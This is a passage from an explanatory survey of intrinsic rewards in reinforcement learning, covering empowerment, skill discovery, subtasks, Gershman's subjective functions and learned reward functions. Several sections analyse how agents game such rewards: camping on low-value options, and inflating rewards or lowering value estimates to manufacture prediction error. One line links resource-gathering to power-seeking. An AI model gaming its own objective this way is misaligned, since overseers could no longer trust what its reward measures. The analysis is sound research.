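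Other agents can be a source of noise too. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports simulations in which dealing with an unpredictable agent lowers empowerment. Agents that maximised empowerment avoided colliding with one another, although they had no rule against collisions.

### Having options and using them

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that earlier work sometimes confused. Potential empowerment is the capacity E(s), the control an agent could exert from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours actually achieves from that state. The paper gives the example of a hiker on a mountain top, who can choose from several trails but uses only one to walk down. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, since coming down would not increase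 its reward.

Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central, meaning that the agent can produce very different futures from them. These states need not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grids, a key at the top of a hallway opens closed areas, and the agent fetches the key before settling in the centre of the room. In another, a wall with a narrow opening divides the grid, and the opening is the most empowered place at long horizons.

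They also asked whether such states are good starting points for an unknown task. Suppose an agent in a world with finitely many states has learned a set of behaviours. Someone then gives every state a random reward, favouring none, and the agent picks the behaviour with the highest expected reward. That reward is at least about half the mutual information of its behaviours (measured in nats, with the variance of the rewards equal to the number of states). This supports the old conjecture that empowerment is useful for many different goals.

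But this guarantee is only a minimum. A state that leads reliably to two places can have more empowerment than one that leads unreliably to three, and still be a worse starting point. The guarantee also disappears if the rewards favour some states over others, as the rewards people care about usually do. Ji and colleagues show that in a continuous world, empowerment can grow without limit while the behaviours all end very close together, so any smooth reward function gives them almost the same reward.

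### Skills as an estimate of empowerment

With five actions, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and nearly 10²¹ of thirty. On open floor, the ten-step sequences lead to only 221 cells. Without noise, an agent could count the reachable cells instead of the sequences. With noise, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of every sequence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that this quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. An agent comparing places would also have to repeat the calculation for each one.

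A cheaper method trains an inverse model, q, like the one in ICM, to guess the action. The reward is

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

If the agent on open floor chooses its five actions equally often and q always gives the action taken a probability of 1, the reward is 0 + 2.32 = 2.32 bits. If q gives that action a probability of 0.5, the reward is −1 + 2.32 = 1.32 bits. Errors in q can only lower the average reward, so this "variational" estimate never exceeds the true empowerment.

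Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. Karol Gregor and colleagues introduced Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) in 2016, and Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) in 2018. Both work in roughly the same way.

1. At the start of an episode, the system draws a skill z at random, for instance a number from 1 to 4.
2. The policy receives z as an extra input and acts on it for the whole episode.
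3. A classifier q tries to infer z from where the agent goes. VIC uses the state in which the skill ends, and DIAYN uses each state along the way.
4. The reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing that skill.

With four skills, a classifier that has no idea gives z a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 0. A probability of 0.5 earns 1 bit, and certainty earns 2 bits. A classifier that leans towards the wrong skill and gives the right one only 0.125 produces a reward of −1. The skills therefore drift apart until each has its own territory. (DIAYN adds a bonus for varied actions within a skill.)

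The territories may be useless, however. Belikov describes an agent that starts in the middle of a disc and can see its own position. The skills can divide the disc like slices of a pie, so that the classifier recognises each skill from the direction of the first small step and the agent collects the full reward without going far. A robot could do the same by waving its arm in a different pattern for each skill. Skill discovery also normally starts every episode from about the same place, so the agent doesn't learn which places would give it more skills to choose from.

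### Which changes count

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) mostly argues for AI systems that empower people, but it also points out a flaw in measuring an agent's control over its own observations. The agent can score highly without gaining any real power over the world. It can get 37.6 bits of measured control by typing eight lower-case letters into a computer's echo command, which prints back whatever it receives. That is many times what the agent could get by walking around. A mirror also raises the score of an agent with a camera, because every movement of its body changes what it sees.

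Cannell proposes measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead. This deals with the mirror, since the agent's arm moves whether or not it is reflected. It works less well for the echo command, because the letters on the screen are part of the world too. The same problem arises wherever the agent can leave marks. In Belikov's example, a robot with a notebook can earn a high reward by writing down random symbols. Two agents can also give each other empowerment by repeating back whatever message they receive.

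Bits measure the number of distinguishable outcomes, not their importance. An agent rewarded in bits therefore gains more from a dial with 1,024 settings (10 bits) than from a lever that opens or closes a dam above a town (1 bit), and it may stay at the dial. Belikov calls this behaviour "camping on a toy" and compares the agent to a player hooked on a computer game. A better estimate of empowerment would not make the agent leave, because it isn't mistaken about its control over the dial.

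In continuous settings, an agent's empowerment can be infinite. For example, an agent that can turn a dial smoothly and without error can choose among infinitely many positions. Designers usually add artificial noise, which makes very small differences indistinguishable and keeps empowerment finite. They can also choose which variables the agent is rewarded for controlling, but then the reward depends on a human judgement about what matters, which it was supposed to avoid.

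Capacity can also include power that an agent could never use. Cannell notes that some strings of characters would give whoever sent them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula takes the maximum over every sequence of actions, including those that nobody could feasibly compute, so it counts the money as if the agent already had it. Estimates based on skills avoid this error because they count only what a trained policy does, but they tend to be too low. For example, a workshop full of tools gets a low score until the agent has learned to use some of them.

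### Control against surprise

Empowerment subtracts H(S′ | A, s), the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. If the agent's world model is accurate, this term equals the expected surprisal, which a prediction-error reward adds. This fits Cannell's claim that maximising control generally reduces surprise, whereas many curiosity rewards encourage agents to seek it.

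Adding the two rewards doesn't help. If both use the same mix of actions, the uncertainty term cancels and leaves H(S′ | s), the variety of next states, whatever causes it. The coin screen then earns 0 + 1 = 1 bit and the light switch earns 1 + 0 = 1 bit, so the agent has no reason to prefer the switch. Adding information gain to the control reward works better, because information gain fades at the coin screen and the agent then earns more at the switch.

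An agent can avoid surprise without having control over its surroundings. An agent facing a blank wall meets no surprises, but it also has nothing to do, so it has no empowerment. Salge and colleagues observe that agents rewarded only for predictability tend to end up in stable, easily predicted surroundings.

The two drives also depend on each other. An agent can't look for places with high empowerment until it can predict what its actions will do, and empowerment does little to reward it for learning this. Salge and colleagues say that an agent with high empowerment and very little knowledge of its environment is in a perfectly satisfactory position by this measure. They describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity, a way to choose among states once the agent knows the local dynamics.

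Cannell's own proposal is a sequence, in which an agent first seeks surprise, then control, and finally makes use of what it has. He treats curiosity as a means to empowerment, since better predictions generally make for better steering. He also cites several ways of combining the drives within one agent:

- Fickinger and colleagues (2021) set them against each other. One part of the agent tries to surprise the other part, which tries to bring the environment under control. The explorer has to find new disorder whenever the controller has mastered the old.
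- Zhao and colleagues (2022) use a mixed objective.
- Hafner and colleagues (2020) treat both as ways of closing the gap between beliefs and the world. The agent can change its beliefs to fit the world, or change the world to fit its beliefs.
- Rhinehart and colleagues (2021) have the agent gather information to reduce its present uncertainty, and seek control to make the future less uncertain.

Objectives that combine prediction and control are elegant, but an agent rewarded only for reducing uncertainty may keep facing a blank wall, so their success depends on what else they reward. Exploring first and seeking control later is the easiest approach to justify, because an untrained agent has to explore anyway.

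### Empowerment in larger worlds

Until recently, most tests of empowerment used small grids or simple machines such as a pendulum. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies together. The skill policy learns distinguishable skills, much as in VIC. The second policy seeks potential empowerment by learning to reach states where those skills will be easy to tell apart. The second policy's reward in a state is the average predicted score of eight random skills that start there. In each training episode, this policy acts for 100 steps, and then one random skill takes over from the state it reached.

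SEE was tested in one environment with a simulated four-legged "ant", in another with a gripper and three blocks, and in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter.

| World | Changes that count | What the agent does first | What its skills then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the ant and a ball | Walks to the centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
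| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the blocks | Moves the gripper behind the blocks | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The agent's inventory | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table | Mine, build, make tools |

The ant has the same body and arena in both tasks, but it goes to the centre in one and to the ball in the other, largely because the designers changed which variables it was rewarded for controlling. They also chose the variables in Craftax-Classic, leaving out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for control over its health might learn a skill for damaging it.

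The agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in each episode without any reward for them. Ji and her colleagues put the best earlier result for an intrinsic exploration reward at about 5.5. The agent also learned to dodge and kill enemies, and early in training it surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables as a kind of house. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft. Seeking options naturally leads an agent to gather resources and stay alive, which is also why safety researchers worry about agents that seek power.

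The comparison with 5.5 is imperfect because the earlier figure comes from another paper and SEE used 0.9 extra simulator steps for every step that counted towards its budget. Counting only the inventory also gives the agent a strong hint, since many achievements consist of collecting or making things. In the robot tasks, the researchers compared SEE with two older methods, VIM and LatentGCE, whose agents often barely moved. The researchers had to write their own versions of both methods because complete code was not public.

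Their tests of the reward itself are more revealing. To measure bits, the skill reward needs a correction that compares the classifier's score for the current skill with its scores for other skills. The correction also discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out for the first 30% of training and phased it in over the next 50%. The agent learned far fewer achievements when the correction was on throughout. It learned the most of the three, more than 9, when the correction was never used, but the reward then no longer estimated empowerment. Exploration therefore probably accounts for a good part of SEE's score in the game, which fits Keller and colleagues' finding that curiosity rewards did better overall than rewards for competence.

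A high empowerment estimate doesn't prove that an agent has useful control, either. Giving the ant a more flexible classifier raised its estimated empowerment, but the ant covered less ground and stayed farther from the centre.

### Making energy scarce

Belikov argues that no change to the agent is likely to cure camping on a toy, because every reward based on information has some version of the problem. What stops animals and people, in his view, is that they run out of resources. He proposes an experiment with predators and prey in which every action uses energy and food restores it. Eating brings no reward in itself. As energy falls, the agent's movements become weaker and noisier, with the amount of noise given by

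σ = min(σ_max, −ln(e / e_max))

where e is the agent's energy. A full agent has no motor noise. At half energy the noise is 0.69, and at a tenth it is 2.3, unless the cap σ_max is lower. Noise of this kind reduces the information that actions carry into the future, so hunger lowers empowerment. An agent that plans far enough ahead should leave its toy to eat and then come back.

The proposed tests include a controllable toy, a noisy television, a communication channel between predators, and prey that try to escape. Belikov would measure how long agents spend with the toy, how much of the world they cover, and how low their energy gets before they go after food. In a control condition, energy would have no effect on movement. This comparison matters because an agent might chase prey for other reasons, such as finding them hard to predict.

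He had not reported any results by September 2026. SEE offers only indirect evidence, because Craftax-Classic already contains hunger, thirst and enemies, and Ji and her colleagues did not run it with these switched off. Scarcity would also not change the agent's preferences. A hungry agent has to leave the dial, but it will go back after eating. If it finds a dial next to a steady supply of food, it never has to leave.

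## How an agent sets its own prediction and control subgoals

Curiosity and empowerment rewards score whatever the agent does without specifying a particular goal. An agent can also set itself a subtask, which is a narrower problem, such as reaching the door or turning on the light, with its own reward and stopping condition. To do this, it needs a format for stating subtasks and a way to choose among them.

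### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts one signal, the reward, under one policy, the agent's own. In 2011 Rich Sutton, who had introduced TD learning, and his co-workers dropped both restrictions. A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any signal the agent can compute, under any policy, up to any stopping point. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build it from four parts:

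- The cumulant c is the signal that the agent adds up, in place of the reward.
- The policy π is the way of behaving that the prediction is about.
- The stopping function β gives the probability of stopping in each state.
- The stopping value z is an extra amount that counts once, in the state where the behaviour stops.

If the behaviour stops at step K, the general value function is the expected value of

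c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹c_K + γᴷ⁻¹z

A robot vacuum cleaner with a light sensor could learn to predict how much light it would collect if it drove straight ahead until it bumped into something. The cumulant is the sensor reading, the policy is "drive forward", the bump is the stopping point and z is 0. If the readings on the way to a wall three steps away are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and γ is 0.9, the correct prediction is 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.486, or about 1.05.

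The robot can turn this prediction into a control subgoal by keeping the signal and changing the policy. It then learns to drive and stop in whatever way collects the most light, and may end up parked at the window. In general, c and z define the subtask, and a policy π and stopping function β, together called an option, are a possible solution.

The robot can learn about driving straight ahead while behaving in other ways. Suppose it picks each of four directions with probability 0.25. To learn about "always go forward", it multiplies the learning update from each forward move by 1 / 0.25 = 4 and ignores the other moves. The same experience can therefore train many predictions and options at once.

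UNREAL, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2016, is a well-known early example. Besides playing for reward, it learned extra policies for "pixel control", each for changing the pixels in one patch of the screen as much as possible. UNREAL never acted on these policies, but learning them helped train the neural network that the main policy also used. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) credits the system with significant gains in difficult visual navigation.

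### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Since almost any signal can define a subtask, an agent can't try them all. Most earlier methods chose subtasks that ignored the main reward, such as finding the shortest path to a doorway. Sutton and colleagues propose keeping the main reward as the cumulant and adding a bonus for stopping in a state that has a particular feature.

In their scheme, a feature is a number that describes the state, such as 1 if the agent is holding an umbrella and 0 if it isn't. The agent's value estimate V(s) is a weighted sum of these features. The stopping value of the subtask for feature i is

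z(s) = V(s) + (bᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

where xᵢ is the feature, wᵢ is its current weight in the value function, and the bonus weight bᵢ is one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time. On a dry day the umbrella's weight might be 0, and on a wet day 0.5. The subtask uses 0.5 even on a dry day, so the agent learns how to fetch an umbrella before it needs one. Since it still counts the ordinary rewards and costs along the way, it won't wade through a pond to get there. If the weight of a feature never changed, the agent could learn it once and would have no further use for the subtask.

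Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 72 cells that form two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in the other. The shortest path from the start to the hallway crosses a grey region where every step gives a reward of −1, so a single step there cancels the goal's entire reward. With γ = 0.99, the best route goes around this region, takes 18 steps and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

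The agent goes through four stages, which give the method its name, STOMP:

1. **Subtask.** The feature is being in the hallway, and its bonus weight is 1.
2. **Option.** The agent wanders at random and learns a policy for reaching the hallway. It also learns to stop wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the value of carrying on. The policy it learns avoids the grey region.
3. **Model.** The agent learns what the option leads to, namely how much reward it collects on the way and where it stops, discounted by the time it takes.
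4. **Planning.** The agent uses its models to update the value of one state after another, each time taking the best result from all the single steps and options available there.

The option helps because it carries value back over many steps in one update. The route to the hallway takes 12 steps, and the goal is 6 steps further on. Once the hallway has its correct value of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, a single update gives the start a value of 0.99¹² × 0.95, or about 0.84. A planner that uses only single steps has to pass the value back one cell at a time, as the TD learner did in the corridor.

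Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single steps alone, but planning with the shortest-path option was slower than either. All three planners eventually found the best policy. Every extra option adds work to each update, and an option that crosses the grey region is seldom worth choosing.

A second test used four rooms, where a third of all moves went in the wrong direction. The agent had one reward-respecting option for each of four hallways. These options again gave the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options and then by "eigenoptions", which follow the large-scale layout of the environment. The option-critic method, which learns its options directly from the main reward without subtasks, gave the slowest planning.

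That last result complicates the comparison, because the option-critic doesn't ignore the reward. Sutton and colleagues explain that it learned only about the places it visited, and its options were often close to random elsewhere. The ranking therefore reflects both how thoroughly the agent learned its options and what the subtasks rewarded. The options clearly made planning faster. Planning with single steps ended slightly ahead of all four methods, but the scores were the planner's own estimates and the difference may mean nothing.

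The bonus must also be small enough for a reward-respecting subtask to actually respect the reward. With a bonus weight of 100, reaching the hallway one step sooner is worth nearly 1, about the penalty for a step in the grey region, and the learned option took the shortest path. With a weight of 10, the option's behavior was in between, and planning was still fast. A weight of 0.1 made planning fastest at first but slowed it later.

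If the main reward is zero everywhere, V is zero too, and the subtask reduces to reaching the feature as soon as possible. An agent without extrinsic reward would need an intrinsic main reward that its subtasks take into account. Otherwise, the choice of features alone would determine what its subtasks aim for. In these experiments, the researchers chose the hallways as features themselves. They say that subtasks for attaining features are probably both the most novel and the least proven of their ideas.

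### OaK, built and unbuilt

Sutton wants the agent to create the features as well. He calls his proposed design OaK, for "options and knowledge", and has presented it in talks since 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every component learns continually and every learned weight has its own step size (learning rate), which the agent also learns. The agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists these as constructing a feature, followed by the four stages of STOMP. In a lecture that The Tech (2026) reported, Sutton said that learning isn't enough and that an agent must be able to become more complex while it runs.

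Some parts of this design exist, but only separately.

| Part of OaK | State of the work |
|---|---|
| The four stages of STOMP | Tested in small grids, one stage after another, with features the researchers chose |
| A separate step size for each weight | Several methods exist |
| New features during learning | One method, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights |
| Choosing features by how much they help planning | Proposed |
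| All the parts running at once | Proposed |

In 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In their interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton still says the architecture will be implemented if everything goes right. He also claims that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it, which is too strong, since the agent in his own two-room experiment did both. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. That version is more plausible, and the two-room experiment doesn't contradict it, because the researchers chose the hallway.

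### Choosing which prediction to practise

An agent with many subtasks must also divide its time among them. Linke and colleagues studied this problem in a simple test bed with a single state, where each action produces a reading from one source. Each source has its own learner, which predicts the source's average reading. The agent should keep the error low across all the learners, but it can't observe that error directly, so it chooses actions to maximise an intrinsic reward computed from the learner that has just received a reading.

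The first problem has four sources. One is constant, two are noisy with a fixed average, like the coin screen, and one has an average that drifts. The agent should learn the constant source quickly, spend enough time on the noisy sources to average out the noise, and then spend most of its time on the drifting source, where there is always more to learn.

The researchers compared 14 intrinsic rewards under more than 50,000 combinations of settings, with 200 runs of each. One of the simplest was Weight Change, which is how far the learner has just moved its estimate:

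reward = step size × size of the error

The following round numbers show why the step size matters so much.

| Source | Typical error | Reward with step size fixed at 0.5 | Adjusted step size | Reward with adjusted step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noisy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Drifting | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a fixed step size, the learner keeps changing its estimate in response to noise, and the agent gets the most intrinsic reward from observing that noise. An existing method called Autostep adjusts the step size. If successive errors tend to have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind its target, and Autostep keeps the step size high. If the errors keep changing sign, Autostep lowers it. Linke and colleagues call a learner that regulates itself in this way "introspective".

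The experiments matched this reasoning. With fixed step sizes, Weight Change drew the agent to the noisy sources. With Autostep, the agent came to favour the drifting source, and prediction errors were about half as large for all the rewards. Weight Change then had the lowest error, 0.108, but two other rewards nearly matched it, at 0.109 and 0.110. Rewarding squared error gave an error of 0.292. In a harder problem with eight sources, one of which jumped occasionally, Weight Change did clearly better than every other reward. Two of the others, including an approximate version of information gain, did worse than choosing sources at random.

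A reward for learning progress, measured as the change in recent squared error, did poorly with introspective learners. An agent that tracks the drifting source well has a steady error, so it seems to be making no progress, even though it would fall behind if it stopped learning. With fixed step sizes, only one of twelve settings of this reward led to the right behaviour, and that setting required the learners to learn slowly. Rewarding learning progress is therefore a safe way to handle the coin screen only while the things worth learning don't change.

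Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should improve the learners and keep the reward simple, instead of designing complicated rewards to make up for learners that can't detect noise. This makes sense, because any measure that could be used to exclude a noisy source from the reward could also be used to slow the learner down. But their agent can sample any source at any time. In a house or a maze, the agent would have to travel to the drifting source first, and each journey would affect what several learners could learn.

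*Control What You Can* (2019), by Sebastian Blaes and colleagues, applies learning progress to control. Its agent treats control over each object as a task and measures how fast its success rate is rising. For example, if its success at moving a ball has risen from 20% to 50%, while its success at moving its own arm has stayed at 95%, it practises with the ball. It also learns which tasks depend on others, such as fetching a tool before moving a heavy object. At first it can't learn this from its success rate, which stays at zero until it happens to have the tool, so it uses surprise to notice such connections. However, the designers had already divided the world into objects for the agent.

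### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

The subtasks in OaK serve a main reward that comes from somewhere else. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own reward function. He contrasts choosing an option, which is like deciding where to pick fruit, with deciding to have a baby, which changes what a person finds rewarding.

He cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play preferred the high ones. The children who were playing had apparently chosen a different goal, and jumping was an efficient way to pursue it. The experiment doesn't show what rule they used to choose that goal.

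In Gershman's proposal, a goal g is a state the agent might try to reach, and choosing g sets the reward to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error, U, which is the expected discounted sum of its future TD errors. Here V is the return that the agent would actually collect in pursuit of the goal, and V̂ is its estimate, which the earlier formulas wrote as V. The first three terms of the sum are

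δ₀ = r₁ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₂ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₃ + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

The first line adds γV̂(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²V̂(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This continues down the list, so the only estimates left are −V̂(s₀) at the beginning and a last term that shrinks to nothing because γ is less than 1 and the estimates are bounded. The rewards add up to the return, whose expected value is V. This leaves

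U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

We can check this against the second walk through the corridor. At the start of that walk, the estimates for A, B and C were 0, 0 and 0.5, and the three TD errors were 0, 0.45 and 0.5. Their discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.81, which equals the true value of A (0.81) minus its estimate at that point (0). The derivation requires the estimates to stay fixed, or at least change slowly, while the agent adds up the errors. Otherwise the amount added on one line would differ from the amount subtracted on the next.

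Suppose a robot can try three goals, and each attempt ends when it succeeds.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer (learnable) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Press a light switch (mastered) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Balance a ball on a ball (overrated) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The robot chooses the drawer. As it practises, V̂ rises towards 0.9 and U falls to 0, so the robot switches to another goal. An agent that maximised V alone would keep returning to whichever goal was easiest to reach.

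An agent rewarded for the size of its errors would score 0.4 for the ball and might keep trying it. Gershman's agent is rewarded for the signed error, so it avoids the ball. This spares it further negative errors but leaves its estimate too high. Gershman suggests that people do something similar when they avoid unwelcome information, and cites people at risk of Huntington's disease who underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. Avoiding the ball is a defect in an agent meant to build accurate predictions, and Weight Change would instead reward it for correcting its estimate.

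The robot can calculate V̂ but doesn't know V, so it needs a separate forecast of its own future errors, which it could learn from past ones. If its attempts at the drawer keep going better than expected, the next one probably will too. A robot guided by this forecast would behave much like one that seeks learning progress. But because V̂ + U = V, a robot with an accurate forecast could also simply add it to V̂, and the drawer would lose its appeal without any practice.

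V also depends on the policy. If the robot doesn't know how to open the drawer, its current policy has a V of 0, and if V̂ is also 0, so is U. The 0.9 in the table applies only if the robot's current policy is already better than V̂ indicates, or if V refers to the policy it will have after practice. The rule therefore does little to help the robot start learning an entirely new goal.

### Five criteria for a good subjective function

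Gershman calls a rule like U a "subjective function" because it depends on the state of the agent as well as the world. He gives five criteria for a good one:

1. The agent should cover a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
2. It should prefer goals that it can achieve now, and move on promptly once it has achieved them.
3. The function should reuse calculations that the agent already makes.
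4. It should be hard to game by self-deception.
5. It should be robust to the designer's choices about what to include in the state, such as hunger.

The third is the easiest to accept, since a TD learner already computes δ. The first two are plausible because mastered goals drop to 0. But Gershman has run no simulations and says the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

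He asserts the fifth without arguing for it in detail, and it can fail. Suppose the robot opens the drawer 90% of the time on a full battery and 30% of the time on a low one, and the two battery levels are equally common. If V̂ ignores the battery, it settles at about 0.6 (leaving out discounting). U is then 0.3 on a full battery and −0.3 on a low one, however long the robot practises. If V̂ takes the battery into account, U is 0 in both cases. This error will affect the robot's choices if its goal selector has access to the battery level but V̂ doesn't.

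Gershman also offers a mixture of value and expected prediction error, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

This gives the agent something to pursue once its estimates are perfect, but it can undermine the first criterion. With α = 0.5, the mastered light switch scores 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, while a harder goal with V = 0.4 and V̂ = 0.1 scores only 0.35, so the robot keeps pressing the switch. With α = 0.1, the scores are 0.09 and 0.31, and it tries the harder goal. Even with the smaller α, each goal's score is just αV once the robot has mastered everything. Every goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival, so the robot ends up preferring whichever goal it can reach soonest and most reliably.

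### Can the agent deceive itself?

An agent that chooses its own rewards could declare every state rewarding. Gershman replies that the agent would come to expect those rewards, so U would fall to 0. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, V is 10. If V̂ starts at 0, U also starts at 10, far above the 0.6 for opening the drawer. With a single estimate for all states and a learning rate of 0.5, each update removes 5% of the gap between V̂ and V, so U takes 55 updates to fall below 0.6. The deception wears off, as Gershman says, but for a while it has a higher U than any honest goal.

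The agent could also keep the deception going by raising the reward. Once V̂ reaches 10, a reward of 2 at every step raises V to 20, so U is 10 again. Gershman's argument covers a constant reward but not one that keeps growing.

An agent can also cheat by learning slowly, so that good results remain surprising. Gershman answers that slow learning reduces the value the agent collects. This is true if the policy learns slowly, but in an actor-critic system the designer can set separate learning rates for the policy and the value function. An agent that already knows the way out of the corridor could keep its value estimates at 0, walk out just as efficiently, and receive a U of 0.81 every time.

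Worse, the formula directly rewards low expectations. If the robot could lower its estimate for the light switch from 0.9 to 0.3, U would rise from 0 to 0.6 with no change in what it can do. The mixture has the same weakness whenever α is less than 1, because a higher V̂ then lowers the score. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, which may determine how susceptible they are to self-deception.

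The agent in his formal model can't make every state rewarding or keep raising its rewards, because each goal gives a reward of exactly 1 in a single state. It also can't rewrite its estimates, which change only through TD learning. These restrictions do more to prevent self-deception than the formula does, but they wouldn't apply to an agent that could edit its own rewards, estimates or learning rates.

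## Learning the reward function itself

Gershman's agent would choose its own rewards, which gives it opportunities to cheat. An outer loop can choose the rewards instead, still without anyone writing them by hand. It adjusts the reward function to raise the trained agent's score on a measure that the agent can't edit.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what the outer loop should look for. They start with a learning agent A, a set of candidate reward functions, and a range of environments from which the agent's own environment is drawn at random. A fitness function F gives a score to the agent's whole history, h. The optimal reward function is

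r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of agent A as it learns from r, and E is the average over environments. F judges the agent and r trains it, and nothing in the definition requires them to be alike.

Much of this literature calls any reward found this way "intrinsic". "Internal reward" is a clearer name, because some of the best of these rewards depend on ordinary facts about the world, such as whether a box is open.

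In one experiment the agent lives in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The food and water are in different corners in different lifetimes. Singh and his colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Even with one lifetime per candidate, this takes 243 million steps, and they averaged over many lifetimes. The best function they found was this:

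| Agent's condition | Fitness | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, thirst lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only function included such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents that got too much reward for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough.

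An agent rewarded only for eating must learn that a drink now makes a meal possible several steps later, and the value of the meal passes back only one step at a time, as in the corridor. The thirst penalty gives the agent an immediate reason to drink. In theory, the agent's learning algorithm (Q-learning) would eventually find the best behaviour without the penalty, so the penalty helps mainly because the agent's life is short.

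In a second experiment, the food is in two boxes. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes, and an open box closes at random. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 candidate reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point.

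Someone watching the first 10,000 steps would probably call this behaviour play. The outer loop had already found that boxes matter in every environment, so the agent's value function only had to learn where they were in this one.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that it is often a mistake to reward an agent directly for what its designer wants, such as eating worms, because real agents have limited memory, planning and learning ability. A different reward can compensate for the particular ways a limited agent fails. The set of candidate rewards includes the designer's own measure of success, so the best candidate can't do worse than that measure. The researchers conjecture that the best one also does no better if the agent has no limits, since such an agent would already do as well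 as possible with the designer's measure.

They tested this in a grid of nine cells that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches the same cell, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

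R = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 if the agent took the action on the previous step, 0.5 if it was two steps ago and 0.9 if it was ten.

| Agent | β₁ | β₂ | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Rewarded only for worms | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
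| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | – | – | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than two, on average, in a run of 200,000 steps. It probably kept returning to where it had found a worm, though the next worm never appears in the same place. The agent ate the most worms when its internal reward mostly favored variety. Under that reward, an action it hadn't taken for ten steps earned 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm.

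In another version, the agent can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps are enough to reach a worm from anywhere, and with that much planning the designer's measure was the best reward. The internal reward made no difference to an agent that couldn't plan at all, because such an agent acts at random whatever its reward. For agents that could plan between one and seven steps ahead, the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

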